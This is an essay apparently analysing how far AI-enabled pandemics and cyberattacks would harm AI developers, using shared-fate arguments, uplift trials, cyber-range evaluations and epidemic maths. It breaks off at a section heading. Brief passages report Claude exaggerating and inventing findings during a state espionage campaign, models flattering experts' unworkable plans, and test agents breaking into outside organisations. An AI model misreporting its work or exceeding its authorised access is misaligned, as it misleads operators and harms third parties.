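# How far AI-enabled bioterrorism and infrastructure cyberattacks would harm AI developers themselves

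## What does it mean to say AI developers share the fate of everyone else?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their models write software and answer questions about biology, and a few of their users may want to cause mass harm. A terrorist group might seek a model's help with an engineered pandemic, a worldwide outbreak of a contagious pathogen that someone made or altered on purpose. A criminal gang or a hostile state might use a model to break into the computers that run a power grid. A misuse catastrophe is mass harm caused by people outside the company who use its AI as a tool.

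How hard a company works to prevent an AI-enabled attack depends partly on who would bear the harm. Economists call a harm an externality when it falls on people other than those who chose the activity that caused it, as when a factory pollutes a river. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, applies this idea to frontier AI. He argues that developers create catastrophic risks they do not bear, such as the risk that a model helps terrorists build a bioweapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may invest too little in reducing harms to third parties, especially harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, calls this problem moral hazard, meaning that people take less care to avoid losses that someone else will cover.

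The opposing view, called the shared-fate argument, is that a large enough catastrophe would harm everyone, including the staff, executives and owners of the companies that build the most capable models (insiders, for short). Insiders can catch the same diseases as their customers, and much of their wealth depends on a working economy. On this view, they therefore have reason to prevent an AI catastrophe.

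### The argument at its strongest

Matthew Barnett set out this argument in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good. His first comment, in June 2024, responded to *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes 2024), a summary of research by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. The research likened AI companies to chemical companies that pollute rivers. Barnett objected that an existential risk, one that threatens humanity's survival, falls on developers as well as the public, so a rational and fully informed developer might have no incentive to race. He worried more that developers may act unwisely simply because nobody can predict well what the wide use of AI will do over decades. He argued that this lack of knowledge calls for more investigation, rather than the tax or similar regulation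 that would suit an externality, a harm imposed on others.

Barnett gave the fuller version in a May 2025 comment on Nate Sharpe's essay *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?* (2025). AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the smartest humans in essentially every domain. Sharpe had described a coordination problem in which nobody wants to urge caution while others surge ahead. Barnett replied that a company cannot push extinction onto outsiders the way a factory pushes out effluent, since extinction kills the engineers and investors as well. He added that the main benefits, which he expects to be higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, also spread far beyond the first company to build AGI. The companies also hold billions of dollars in equity that a catastrophic failure would wipe out, and their founders and employees live in the "metaphorical blast radius". He concluded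 that each company's private calculation already contains "a big slice of the social calculus". He attributed the apparent race to companies disagreeing about how likely disaster is and how much growth matters, with each picking the pace that fits its own beliefs. Barnett wants AI to move faster because of what it could do for billions of people alive today, as he explained in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026).

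Barnett's use of a model by the Stanford economist Charles Jones supports this case less than it seems to. In the model, a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who weighs everyone's interests, decides how far to take AI research when more of it brings both growth and a chance of extinction. Barnett's comment correctly points out that nothing in the model lets one party take the gains while another takes the risk, but a model with only one decision-maker cannot include such a conflict. The argument therefore depends on the factual claims about who gains and who dies.

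Weil had already said a year earlier, in Daniel Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that a developer who destroys the world dies too. He said this is bad for the developer, but far less bad than the loss of eight billion people and all future civilisation. Weil wants companies to be as cautious as someone who owned the whole world and stood to lose it, and he proposes to make them so through punitive damages, which are court awards beyond the harm in the case at hand. Both men therefore think the developer has a motive for caution, but they disagree about whether it is anywhere near large enough.

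Barnett's point about benefits matters more here than how widely the harm would spread. Someone who bears a millionth of a technology's harm and receives a millionth of its benefit will weigh the two as humanity would. Developers' incentives differ from humanity's when the benefit is more concentrated than the harm. New medicines and economic growth may well spread as widely as the danger, but salaries, share-price gains and a lead over competitors are less widely shared. Barnett counts billions in equity as something developers could lose, but they could also increase the value of that equity by releasing a product early.

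Competition can weaken the motive further, even when everyone would die. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (David Tan, 2025) models two players racing to deploy AGI when nearly the whole prize goes to whoever arrives first. A catastrophe would do damage D to each player, and a player who holds back still suffers D if the rival goes ahead and the rival's system fails. In simplified form, the player chooses between a prize with the risk of D and no prize with the same risk, so making D larger does not slow the race. Each player also counts only its own loss, although a catastrophe would do 2D of damage to the two players combined.

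The result depends heavily on the assumptions that second place is worth almost nothing and that the rival will press on regardless. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can hold once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Both models concern an AGI that acts in ways its makers did not intend. For misuse, the risk stops affecting a company's choice only to the extent that an attacker it turned away would get the same help from someone else's model. Where the company's safeguards would stop the attack, its own stake in the outcome still affects that choice.

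### Why misuse is the harder test

Barnett's argument relies on extinction, which would kill everyone, whereas most misuse catastrophes would leave many people alive. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, a research institute that works on national security, argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that causing human extinction would be much harder than popular fiction suggests. RAND's May 2025 report on extinction risk from AI, quoted in The Sociable, examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering. It found extinction implausible in all three cases unless someone deliberately sought it, and even then the attacker would have to overcome significant constraints. RAND acknowledged that combining several methods would make extinction more likely.

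Nearly any pandemic or blackout that a terrorist group or hostile state could realistically cause would fall somewhere between a failed attack and one that kills everybody. Some people would die or lose their livelihoods and others would not, depending partly on chance but also on their age, country, job and savings. Insiders may survive, possibly at a much higher rate than the general population. An insider who expects to survive can treat the event as harm to other people, which nobody can do with extinction, so the comparison with the factory and the river becomes fair again.

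If courts, customers and governments survive a catastrophe, they can penalize the AI company afterwards. A misuse catastrophe may therefore have lasting consequences for the company even if it does little personal harm to the people who work there, whereas extinction would kill them all and leave no one to impose penalties. A fair test of the shared-fate argument has to count both the personal harm to insiders and the later consequences for their company.

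### Five routes to a loss

An attack can cost an insider something by five routes.

1. Injury or death: the pathogen infects the insider, or the hospital loses power while the insider is in it.
2. Business loss: customers stop buying, data centres go dark, and the insider's shares or salary shrink along with the economy.
3. Legal damages: victims sue the company and win.
4. Lost reputation: customers, recruits and investors turn away because attackers used this company's model.
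5. Regulation: a government answers the attack with fines, bans or costly rules.

Let *p* be the probability that the attack happens in a given period, and let *H*, *B*, *D*, *R* and *G* stand for what the five routes, in that order, would cost the insider on average if it did happen. (*D* here means damages, and has nothing to do with the D in Tan's model.) Then:

expected loss = *p* × (*H* + *B* + *D* + *R* + *G*)

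Each letter in the bracket is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. *H*, for instance, is the chance that the attack kills the insider times the value the insider puts on staying alive, plus a similar term for injury.

The first two routes, infection in a pandemic and economic collapse, harm an insider whether the attackers used the insider's own model, a competitor's model or no AI at all. Damages and lost reputation depend on blame, so they fall mainly on the company whose model the attackers used. With regulation, a government may punish one company or tighten the rules for the whole industry. The shared-fate argument in its pure form rests on *H* and *B*. If those turn out to be small, most of the motive to prevent attacks has to come from the threat of lawsuits, lost customers and regulation.

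The mix also varies among insiders. After a scandal, a founder whose wealth is mostly in company shares would find it harder to escape the loss than a salaried engineer, who can change jobs.

### Relative exposure and the share of the harm

People who say that developers are "in the same boat" as everyone else often confuse relative exposure with the share of harm borne. Relative exposure is an insider's risk of being harmed by an event, divided by the average person's risk. A value of 1 means that insiders face the same risk as the average person, and a value of 0.1 means that they face a tenth of it. The share of harm borne is the fraction of the total damage that falls on insiders as a group. Insiders can have high relative exposure and still bear a minute share of the harm.

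If a pandemic killed 1% of humanity, about 82 million people, and 10,000 insiders faced the average risk, 100 of them would die. Their relative exposure would be 1, so in this sense they would fully share everyone's fate. But their deaths would make up about one millionth of the total. The table compares this case with extinction and with a pandemic that insiders mostly avoid.

| | Pandemic kills 1%, insiders at average risk | Pandemic kills 1%, insiders at a tenth of average risk | Extinction |
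|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths worldwide | 82 million | 82 million | 8.2 billion |
| Deaths among 10,000 insiders | 100 | 10 | 10,000 |
| One insider's chance of dying | 1% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Relative exposure | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Insiders' share of all deaths | 1 in 820,000 | 1 in 8.2 million | 1 in 820,000 |

As the last column shows, insiders make up the same share of the deaths in a bad pandemic as in human extinction, because that share depends only on their relative exposure and how few of them there are. But each insider's own chance of dying rises from 1% to certainty. Barnett's argument appeals to that certainty and Weil's reply appeals to the share, so they concern different rows of the table.

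If each insider has 20 close relatives and friends, including them expands the group to 210,000 people and raises its share of the deaths to about 1 in 39,000. That is 21 times the insiders' own share, but still tiny. Insiders may also refuse to put strangers at risk because they care about them, as many people would. But the shared-fate argument is supposed to work even on insiders who lack that conscience.

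### What a one per cent risk is worth

AI developers who would bear only a tiny share of a disaster's harm can still have a significant motive to prevent it. Economists use the value of a statistical life to measure how much people will give up to reduce their chance of dying. US agencies generally set it at $10 million, according to an article on Jones's work by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies this measure to AI and calculates that avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of average US output per head. He also notes that during Covid-19 the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP to counter a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. For highly paid insiders the figure is probably well above $100,000, since estimates of this value tend to rise with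 income. Even at $100,000 each, 10,000 insiders who foresaw an AI-enabled pandemic with a 1% chance of killing each of them would together pay $1 billion to avoid that risk, enough to fund a good deal of safety work at a company.

No insider can make that purchase. The 1% risk of death applies only if the pandemic happens, and a company's safeguards change the chance of a pandemic by some smaller amount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of such a pandemic next year is 1% and that one company could cut it to 0.9% by tightening its safeguards. Each insider's own risk of death then falls by one in 100,000, which is worth $100 at $10 million a life, or $1 million for all 10,000 insiders. The same step prevents an expected 82,000 deaths worldwide, worth $820 billion at the same American figure. That figure is too high for most of the world, but a hundredth of it would still put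 the benefit at over $8 billion. If the safeguards cost $100 million, they would clearly be worthwhile for humanity, but the reduction in the insiders' own risk would be worth only a hundredth of the cost.

A single employee has less influence still. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an engineer who thinks that AI will probably kill everyone but that staying in the job barely changes the odds, while the salary and prestige are certain. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this explanation overdone. They put more weight on wishful thinking and on a culture that has grown used to extreme risks, and they list inventors harmed by their own work, such as Max Valier, a rocket pioneer who died in 1930 when one of his engines exploded. Because these cases were picked for their bad endings, they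 cannot show how often danger makes people careful, but they do show that a full personal stake does not guarantee good judgement. On this point Yudkowsky and Soares are surprisingly close to Barnett, who also attributes reckless behaviour to mistaken beliefs.

Asteroid defence protects everyone on Earth whoever pays for it, so spending on it offers a rough check on how governments handle shared dangers. In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, Judith Chevalier (2025) makes a back-of-envelope estimate that the US programme implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the benchmark she takes from Jones. Europe spends about half as much per head as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing. She suspects free-riding, though she allows that voters may instead misjudge very small probabilities. The US government acts for 340 million people, so its stake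 in preventing a global disaster is far larger than that of any company's staff and shareholders.

Chevalier also notes that precautions against Covid-19 worked differently, because people who stayed at home mostly protected themselves. An insider who fears an engineered pandemic can make the same choice by paying for a personal refuge. The insider gets all the safety that the refuge provides, whereas all 10,000 insiders together get about a millionth of the safety that a better safeguard provides.

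## How much does AI help an outsider carry out a mass attack?

Whatever an attack would cost an insider, the loss counts only in proportion to *p*, the probability that the attack happens. AI can raise *p* by encouraging more people to try, or by giving each of them a better chance. While successful attacks are rare, *p* is roughly the number of attempts times the chance that each succeeds, added up over the different kinds of attacker:

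*p* ≈ (novices who try × their chance) + (skilled groups who try × their chance) + (states that try × their chance)

Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success from using AI instead of other sources, such as a search engine. Researchers often report it as a ratio, which can mislead. Suppose AI raised a novice's chance of success from one in a million to one in 100,000, a ratio of ten. A hundred such novices would together add less than a tenth of a percentage point to *p*. One skilled group whose chance rose from 10% to 14% would add four points, although its ratio is only 1.4.

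### Novices in a laboratory

The most direct evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a working laboratory in the summer of 2025. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 had the internet alone. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology answers. Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The staff judging the results did not know who had used AI.

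Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and usually got further through the steps of each task. Because so few people finished, the researchers later pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

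The result surprised specialists. Biology experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others would finish. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, wrote that several people had lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, published his account.

It is debatable how far they should have lowered them, because the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the internet group's.

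Even if the uplift is real and this large, it would change an insider's personal risk very little. Take the pandemic imagined earlier, which has a 1% chance of happening next year and would kill 1% of humanity. If AI multiplied its probability by 1.4, an insider at average risk would face an additional one-in-25,000 chance of death, equivalent to a $400 loss if a life is valued at $10 million. At the top of the interval, the loss is about $1,600. These figures cover the help from all companies' models, so any one company's share is smaller.

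The calculation makes the large assumption that uplift on a laboratory task equals uplift on a whole attack. The researchers supplied a laboratory and materials, and did not ask anyone to join the tasks into one continuous project. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that no public experiment has tested whether AI helps people make disease-causing viruses or bacteria, or sustain production long enough to make a weapon at scale. AI might help more with those stages than with the tasks in the trial, or novices might fail at them whatever advice they get.

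### Why newer models could change the result

Some readers of the trial blamed the poor results on tacit knowledge, the practical skill learned by doing experiments rather than reading about them. If that was the main obstacle, better models would help only a little. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reviewing the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. The work was a joint project of RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks.

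Choosing which materials to combine requires no manual skill. In the original count, 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but many of them had requested several sets and then used a wrong one. Another four chose correctly but applied the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the hands-on work, and 12 of them did, a rate of 41% instead of the 21% that the original count implied.

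The reanalysis weakens the case that tacit knowledge is the main barrier, though by less than one might infer from the jump from 21% to 41%. People who chose the right materials may have been more capable to begin with, and those who chose the wrong ones might have failed at the lab work anyway. More important for the present, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly worded questions better.

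Biologists disagree about how much an attacker's inexperience protects the public. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology quoted in Hindustan Times, stresses how hard it is to get from genetic material to a working virus. In the same article, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed veterans of Cold War weapons programmes, points out that anyone who needs a model's help will not notice when its advice is wrong. Her point is a good explanation of what happened in 2025, but the protection it describes weakens as models make fewer errors.

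Test scores are a poor substitute for a new trial. The best-known test, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, covers how to carry out laboratory procedures and work out why an experiment has failed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the test to assess a new model, explains that it leaves out explicitly hazardous material. About three dozen leading virologists averaged 22% on the portions they took. Biology novices with AI scored 28% in a study by Scale AI, while recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times. The novices therefore got much less out of the models than the models could deliver.

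A higher test score for a 2026 model is weak evidence that novices would now succeed in the laboratory. METR reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Participants in the Active Site trial could use o3, yet the AI group showed no measurable advantage on the core tasks. If a model corrects specific errors that stopped people in the laboratory, that is better evidence, but nobody knows how many of those people would have finished with correct advice.

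Active Site planned to publish a second trial later in 2026, but in November of that year Rodriguez and colleagues were still discussing what future studies of newer models might find. Until such a study appears, 1.4 is an estimate for novices using mid-2025 models, and the interval around it does not account for changes since then. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that a frontier model could do.

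### Trained biologists and state laboratories

A trained biologist can recognise some bad advice and has the manual skills that novices lack. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic found that biologists with doctorates worked much faster and wrote better experimental plans with its models than colleagues who had only the internet. But every plan contained at least one error that would have made the experiment fail. The models also tended to encourage experts who proposed unworkable ideas.

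Later statements from Anthropic were less reassuring. In the June 2026 system card (a published safety report) for its Mythos 5 model, the company wrote that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In September, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on attempts to misuse its Claude models. According to passages quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026), the company's 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user do dangerous biological research, but the company could no longer give that assurance for its current models.

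Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published the September report (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*), so it had reason to present its models as both powerful and well guarded. But its statements also expose it to criticism and tighter rules, and no outside body has published a laboratory trial that could confirm or refute them.

The September report described five cases of researchers using, or trying to use, Claude for biology that could support weapons. Several had links to state institutions, and the work could also have had medical uses. In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about a dangerous virus. Safeguards blocked the researcher from the most capable models, and Anthropic judged that the weaker ones gave only limited uplift, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked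 AI use linked to biological weapons research* (2026). In another, users reached Claude through a platform that sent any request Claude refused to competitors' models with looser safeguards. Refusing such a request has downsides for the company and may hinder the attacker very little.

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the five cases show serious research by "state actors of concern who routinely evade our access controls". Anthropic did not treat the cases as evidence of an imminent attack. State laboratories like these already have specialists, equipment and money, so AI would mainly speed up their work. A small private group with one or two trained members may gain more, because AI could stand in for colleagues the group cannot hire. No public trial has tested this. Righetti considers trials with expert teams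 essential but much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and researchers have no settled way to score original work.

### Attacks on computer networks

In biology a person still has to do the laboratory work, whereas a model with access to a network can carry out much of a cyberattack itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this ability with cyber ranges, simulated networks built for models to attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours.

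In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first success, by Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower is more relevant to attacks on infrastructure because it focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. Part of the rise from 3 to 6 may be luck, since each model had only ten attempts, but no model had finished either range before April.

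Both ranges are easier than most real targets. The networks are small, and the model starts with access to them. They have no security staff or defensive software to stop it, and it is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. AI agents can certainly break into some real systems, since in 2026 agents being tested by their own developers broke into outside organisations. But an attacker who controls a company's network is still far from being able to cause a blackout that lasts long enough to kill people.

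The ranges also measure what a model can do alone and don't compare attackers who have AI with attackers who don't. The uplift depends on the user. Somebody with no hacking skills gains the equivalent of an expert's labour, while an intelligence agency adds to the expert labour it already has.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002, that used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results.

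The 80–90% figure describes how the group divided the work, but it does not measure uplift. A well-funded state team might have broken into the same organisations without AI, given more people or more time. The group was also stealing information rather than trying to shut anything down. The campaign is good evidence that AI can carry out much of an attack on real organisations, but it does little to show that AI makes destruction on a national scale more likely.

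AI may change the prospects of lone attackers more. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they organised the AI's work rather than for their technical skill. CyberScoop (2026) reported that by September the company was claiming AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. One of Anthropic's examples was a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced tools for breaking into software. The claim probably goes too far for attacks on infrastructure, where a state can also draw on intelligence about its targets and years of preparation. Anthropic's evidence also comes only from accounts it caught, which may overrepresent careless users.

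### The public record so far

As of November 2026, no AI-enabled mass-casualty attack, biological or cyber, was publicly known. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* stated in October that there was no public evidence of an AI agent starting its own biological weapons project or releasing a pathogen. In the companies' reports, the closest case to a lone would-be bioterrorist is a person who asked Google's Gemini model for a complete technical guide to making biological weapons. Google disclosed the attempt in September, according to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026).

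The absence of an attack makes a very high value of *p* unlikely, but it is only weak evidence against the small values that matter here. If the probability of an AI-enabled pandemic were 1% a year, the world would still have a 97% chance of going three years without one. The models biologists worry about most are also less than a year old, and almost none of the misuse Anthropic described in September involved its most powerful models.

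## Would an engineered pandemic reach the people who build AI?

If an attack happened, the physical harm to an insider, *H* in the formula for expected loss, would depend heavily on whether the disease spreads from person to person. An attacker using a non-contagious germ decides roughly whom to expose, but one using a contagious germ chooses only the first victims, and everyone after them catches the disease from someone already infected.

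### The 2001 anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted envelopes of anthrax spores to American news organisations and politicians. Anthrax spores can infect people who inhale or touch them, but patients almost never pass the disease on. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2002) reports 22 cases. Eleven people had inhaled the spores, and five of them died. The other eleven had skin infections and survived.

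Investigators recovered four envelopes, addressed to the NBC news anchor Tom Brokaw, the editor of the New York Post, and Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. No senator or news anchor fell ill, but assistants to two anchors did. Twelve of the 22 patients handled mail for a living, and six others worked for media companies. Daschle's staff opened his envelope, recognised the danger and soon began taking antibiotics. Of the 625 people tested after possible exposure in the building, 28 had spores in their noses, yet nobody from Daschle's office was among the 22 patients.

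Postal workers had handled the same envelope days earlier, unwarned. *Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak among Postal Workers, Washington, D.C., 2001* (Dewan, Fry and colleagues, 2002) describes four cases at the Washington mail centre, among people whose shifts did not overlap. Two of the five people who died in the attacks were postal workers. Another was a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut with no known link to any target. *Bioterrorism-related Inhalational Anthrax in an Elderly Woman, Connecticut, 2001* (Griffith, Mead and colleagues, 2003) reports spores on 4 of the 13 sorting machines at her regional postal centre, so she may have caught the disease from mail contaminated there. Most people who worked near the letters stayed well. *Epidemiologic Investigations of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, New Jersey, 2001* (Greene, Reefhuis and colleagues, 2002) reports that 1.2% of the 170 employees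 present on 9 October at the New Jersey centre that sorted the letters became ill.

AI insiders would face little risk from an attack like this unless the attacker targeted their company, and even then a mailroom worker or an assistant would be in more danger than the chief executive. A large release of spores into the air would be less selective, but who died would still depend largely on where it happened. A release over San Francisco would put many insiders at far more than the average person's risk, but very few would be at risk from a release over almost any other city.

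### How contagion spreads the risk

Nobody can aim a pandemic or reliably keep it away from their own side. A government that released a contagious pathogen would endanger its own population, which gives most governments a reason not to. A small group that wants to kill as many people as possible may not care. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) warn that AI and cheaper DNA synthesis are giving new groups abilities that only state programmes used to have, so the caution of governments protects the public less than it once did.

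Epidemiologists use the final-size equation to estimate how far an outbreak will go if nobody does anything to stop it:

*z* = 1 − exp(−*R*₀*z*)

Here *z* is the fraction of the population that has caught the disease by the end of the outbreak. *R*₀, the basic reproduction number, is the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. The function exp(*x*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*.

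*Optimal but unequitable prophylactic distribution of vaccine* derives the equation by adding up all the risk of infection that one person meets over the whole outbreak, a total it calls Λ. If infections strike at random, the person's chance of escaping them all is exp(−Λ). Suppose that *Z* people out of a population of *N* eventually fall ill, and that everybody mixes equally. Each patient makes enough infectious contacts to infect *R*₀ people, spread evenly over the population, so each person's total risk is Λ = *R*₀*Z*/*N* = *R*₀*z*. The chance that one person escapes must also equal the fraction of the population that escapes, so 1 − *z* = exp(−*R*₀*z*), which can be rearranged to give the equation.

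Because *z* appears on both sides, the simplest way to solve the equation is to guess and check. For an *R*₀ of 2, a guess of 0.8 makes the right-hand side 1 − exp(−1.6), or 0.798, so the answer is very close to 80%. The disease infects about 58% of people when *R*₀ is 1.5 and about 94% when *R*₀ is 3.

In this model an insider's relative exposure is exactly 1, but only because the equation assumes everyone mixes equally. Real people can avoid one another. If an insider has only a fraction *c* of the average person's contacts with infectious people, the insider's chance of infection becomes 1 − exp(−*cR*₀*z*). Insiders are too few for their caution to change *z* noticeably.

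| *R*₀ | Average person's chance of infection | Insider with half the average contact | Insider with a tenth of the average contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 35% | 8% |
| 2 | 80% | 55% | 15% |
| 3 | 94% | 76% | 25% |

Halving contact cuts the insider's risk of infection by about 40% when *R*₀ is 1.5, but by only 20% when it is 3. At an *R*₀ of 3, the average person is exposed enough to be infected nearly three times over, so half that exposure is usually still enough to infect them. Even someone who avoids 90% of their usual contact has a one-in-four chance of infection. Partial precautions therefore protect an insider less when the pathogen is more contagious.

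Wealth and connections help more with getting treatment than with avoiding infection. *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models*, which derives a more detailed version of the equation, shows that hospital and intensive care do not affect the total number of infections, though good care can still save a patient's life, at least while hospitals have room. In the same analysis, an outbreak starts to shrink once a fraction 1 − 1/*R*₀ of people are immune, which is two thirds for an *R*₀ of 3. An uncontrolled outbreak continues well past that point. An insider who wanted to escape infection would therefore need to avoid everyone only for the months until it ended, and could then go out with little risk of another large wave, provided that survivors stay immune.

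### Who died of COVID-19

Deaths during COVID-19 are one way to check how unequal contact is in practice. *Excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic among Californians* (Chen, Glymour and colleagues, 2021) uses 356,188 death records of people aged 18 to 65 in California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based. It uses deaths from 2016 to early 2020 to forecast how many people in each line of work would have died without the pandemic, then compares the forecast with actual deaths between March and November 2020. The difference, called excess mortality, was 11,628 deaths, only half of which the authorities had recorded as COVID-19.

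| Line of work | Excess deaths per 100,000 people | Ratio to the state average |
|---|---|---|
| Transport and logistics | 91 | 2.0 |
| Facilities, including cleaning and construction | 83 | 1.8 |
| Food and agriculture | 75 | 1.6 |
| All Californians aged 18–65 | 46 | 1.0 |
| Health and emergency services | 30 | 0.7 |
| Sectors classed as not essential | 17 | 0.4 |

Information technology falls in the bottom row, with finance, defence and every other job the researchers did not count as essential. If software staff were typical of that group, their exposure was about 0.4 times that of other working-age Californians and about a fifth of a transport worker's. But excess deaths varied widely within the group. Black workers in these "not essential" sectors had 81 excess deaths per 100,000, well above the state average, while the estimate for white workers was slightly below zero and too imprecise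 to distinguish from zero.

Staying at home can be only part of the reason office workers had fewer excess deaths. Many health workers were exposed to the virus at work, yet they had fewer excess deaths than the average Californian. People in different jobs also differ in income, housing and health. Chen and colleagues found that deaths in the non-essential group rose by 12%, compared with 22% for the state. That gap is narrower than the one in the table because people in non-essential jobs were less likely to die even before the pandemic.

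Billingsley, Brandén and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 mortality across occupations and secondary risks for elderly individuals*, tried to separate the effect of an occupation from the characteristics of the people in it. They used Sweden's population registers to follow 4.6 million workers aged 20 to 66 from March 2020 to February 2021. Of these workers, 409 died of COVID-19. Adjusted only for age, sex and residence in Stockholm, the risk of dying from COVID-19 was more than four times as high for taxi and bus drivers as for skilled workers in IT, economics or administration. After further adjustment for education, income and country of birth, the drivers' risk was 1.41 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Workers' own risk did not clearly depend on how many people in their occupation could work from home.

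Sweden never imposed a formal lockdown, and 409 deaths are too few to compare many occupations precisely. But British figures raise similar doubts. The UK's Office for National Statistics reported high COVID-19 death rates among taxi drivers, security guards, chefs and others who deal with the public. *Occupational differences in COVID-19 incidence, severity, and mortality in the United Kingdom* notes that those figures took account of age but not of ethnicity, deprivation or where people lived. *Was the risk of death among the population of teachers* (Lewis, Dack and colleagues, 2021) found that occupations in England and Wales with high death rates from COVID-19 tended to have high death rates from other causes.

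These objections matter a great deal for deciding whether to make taxis safer, but less for the shared-fate argument, because insiders have high incomes and education as well as desk jobs. Software engineers were less likely to die, whether because of remote work or money. The simple gap between occupations is therefore the better guide to insiders' exposure in a similar pandemic, even though it is a poor guide to what caused the difference.

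Age widens the gap further. In the Swedish data, about 9 in every 100,000 workers died of COVID-19, compared with about 450 in every 100,000 people aged 67 or over who lived with a worker. An AI company's staff are mostly of working age, so their exposure to COVID-19 relative to the whole population was probably well below 0.4. Working from home may also have protected their families. Billingsley and colleagues estimate that an older person's risk was 1.73 times as high if the worker in the household had a job that nobody could do from home rather than one that everybody could. This estimate adjusts for the older person's own income, education and origin.

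### How much warning would insiders have?

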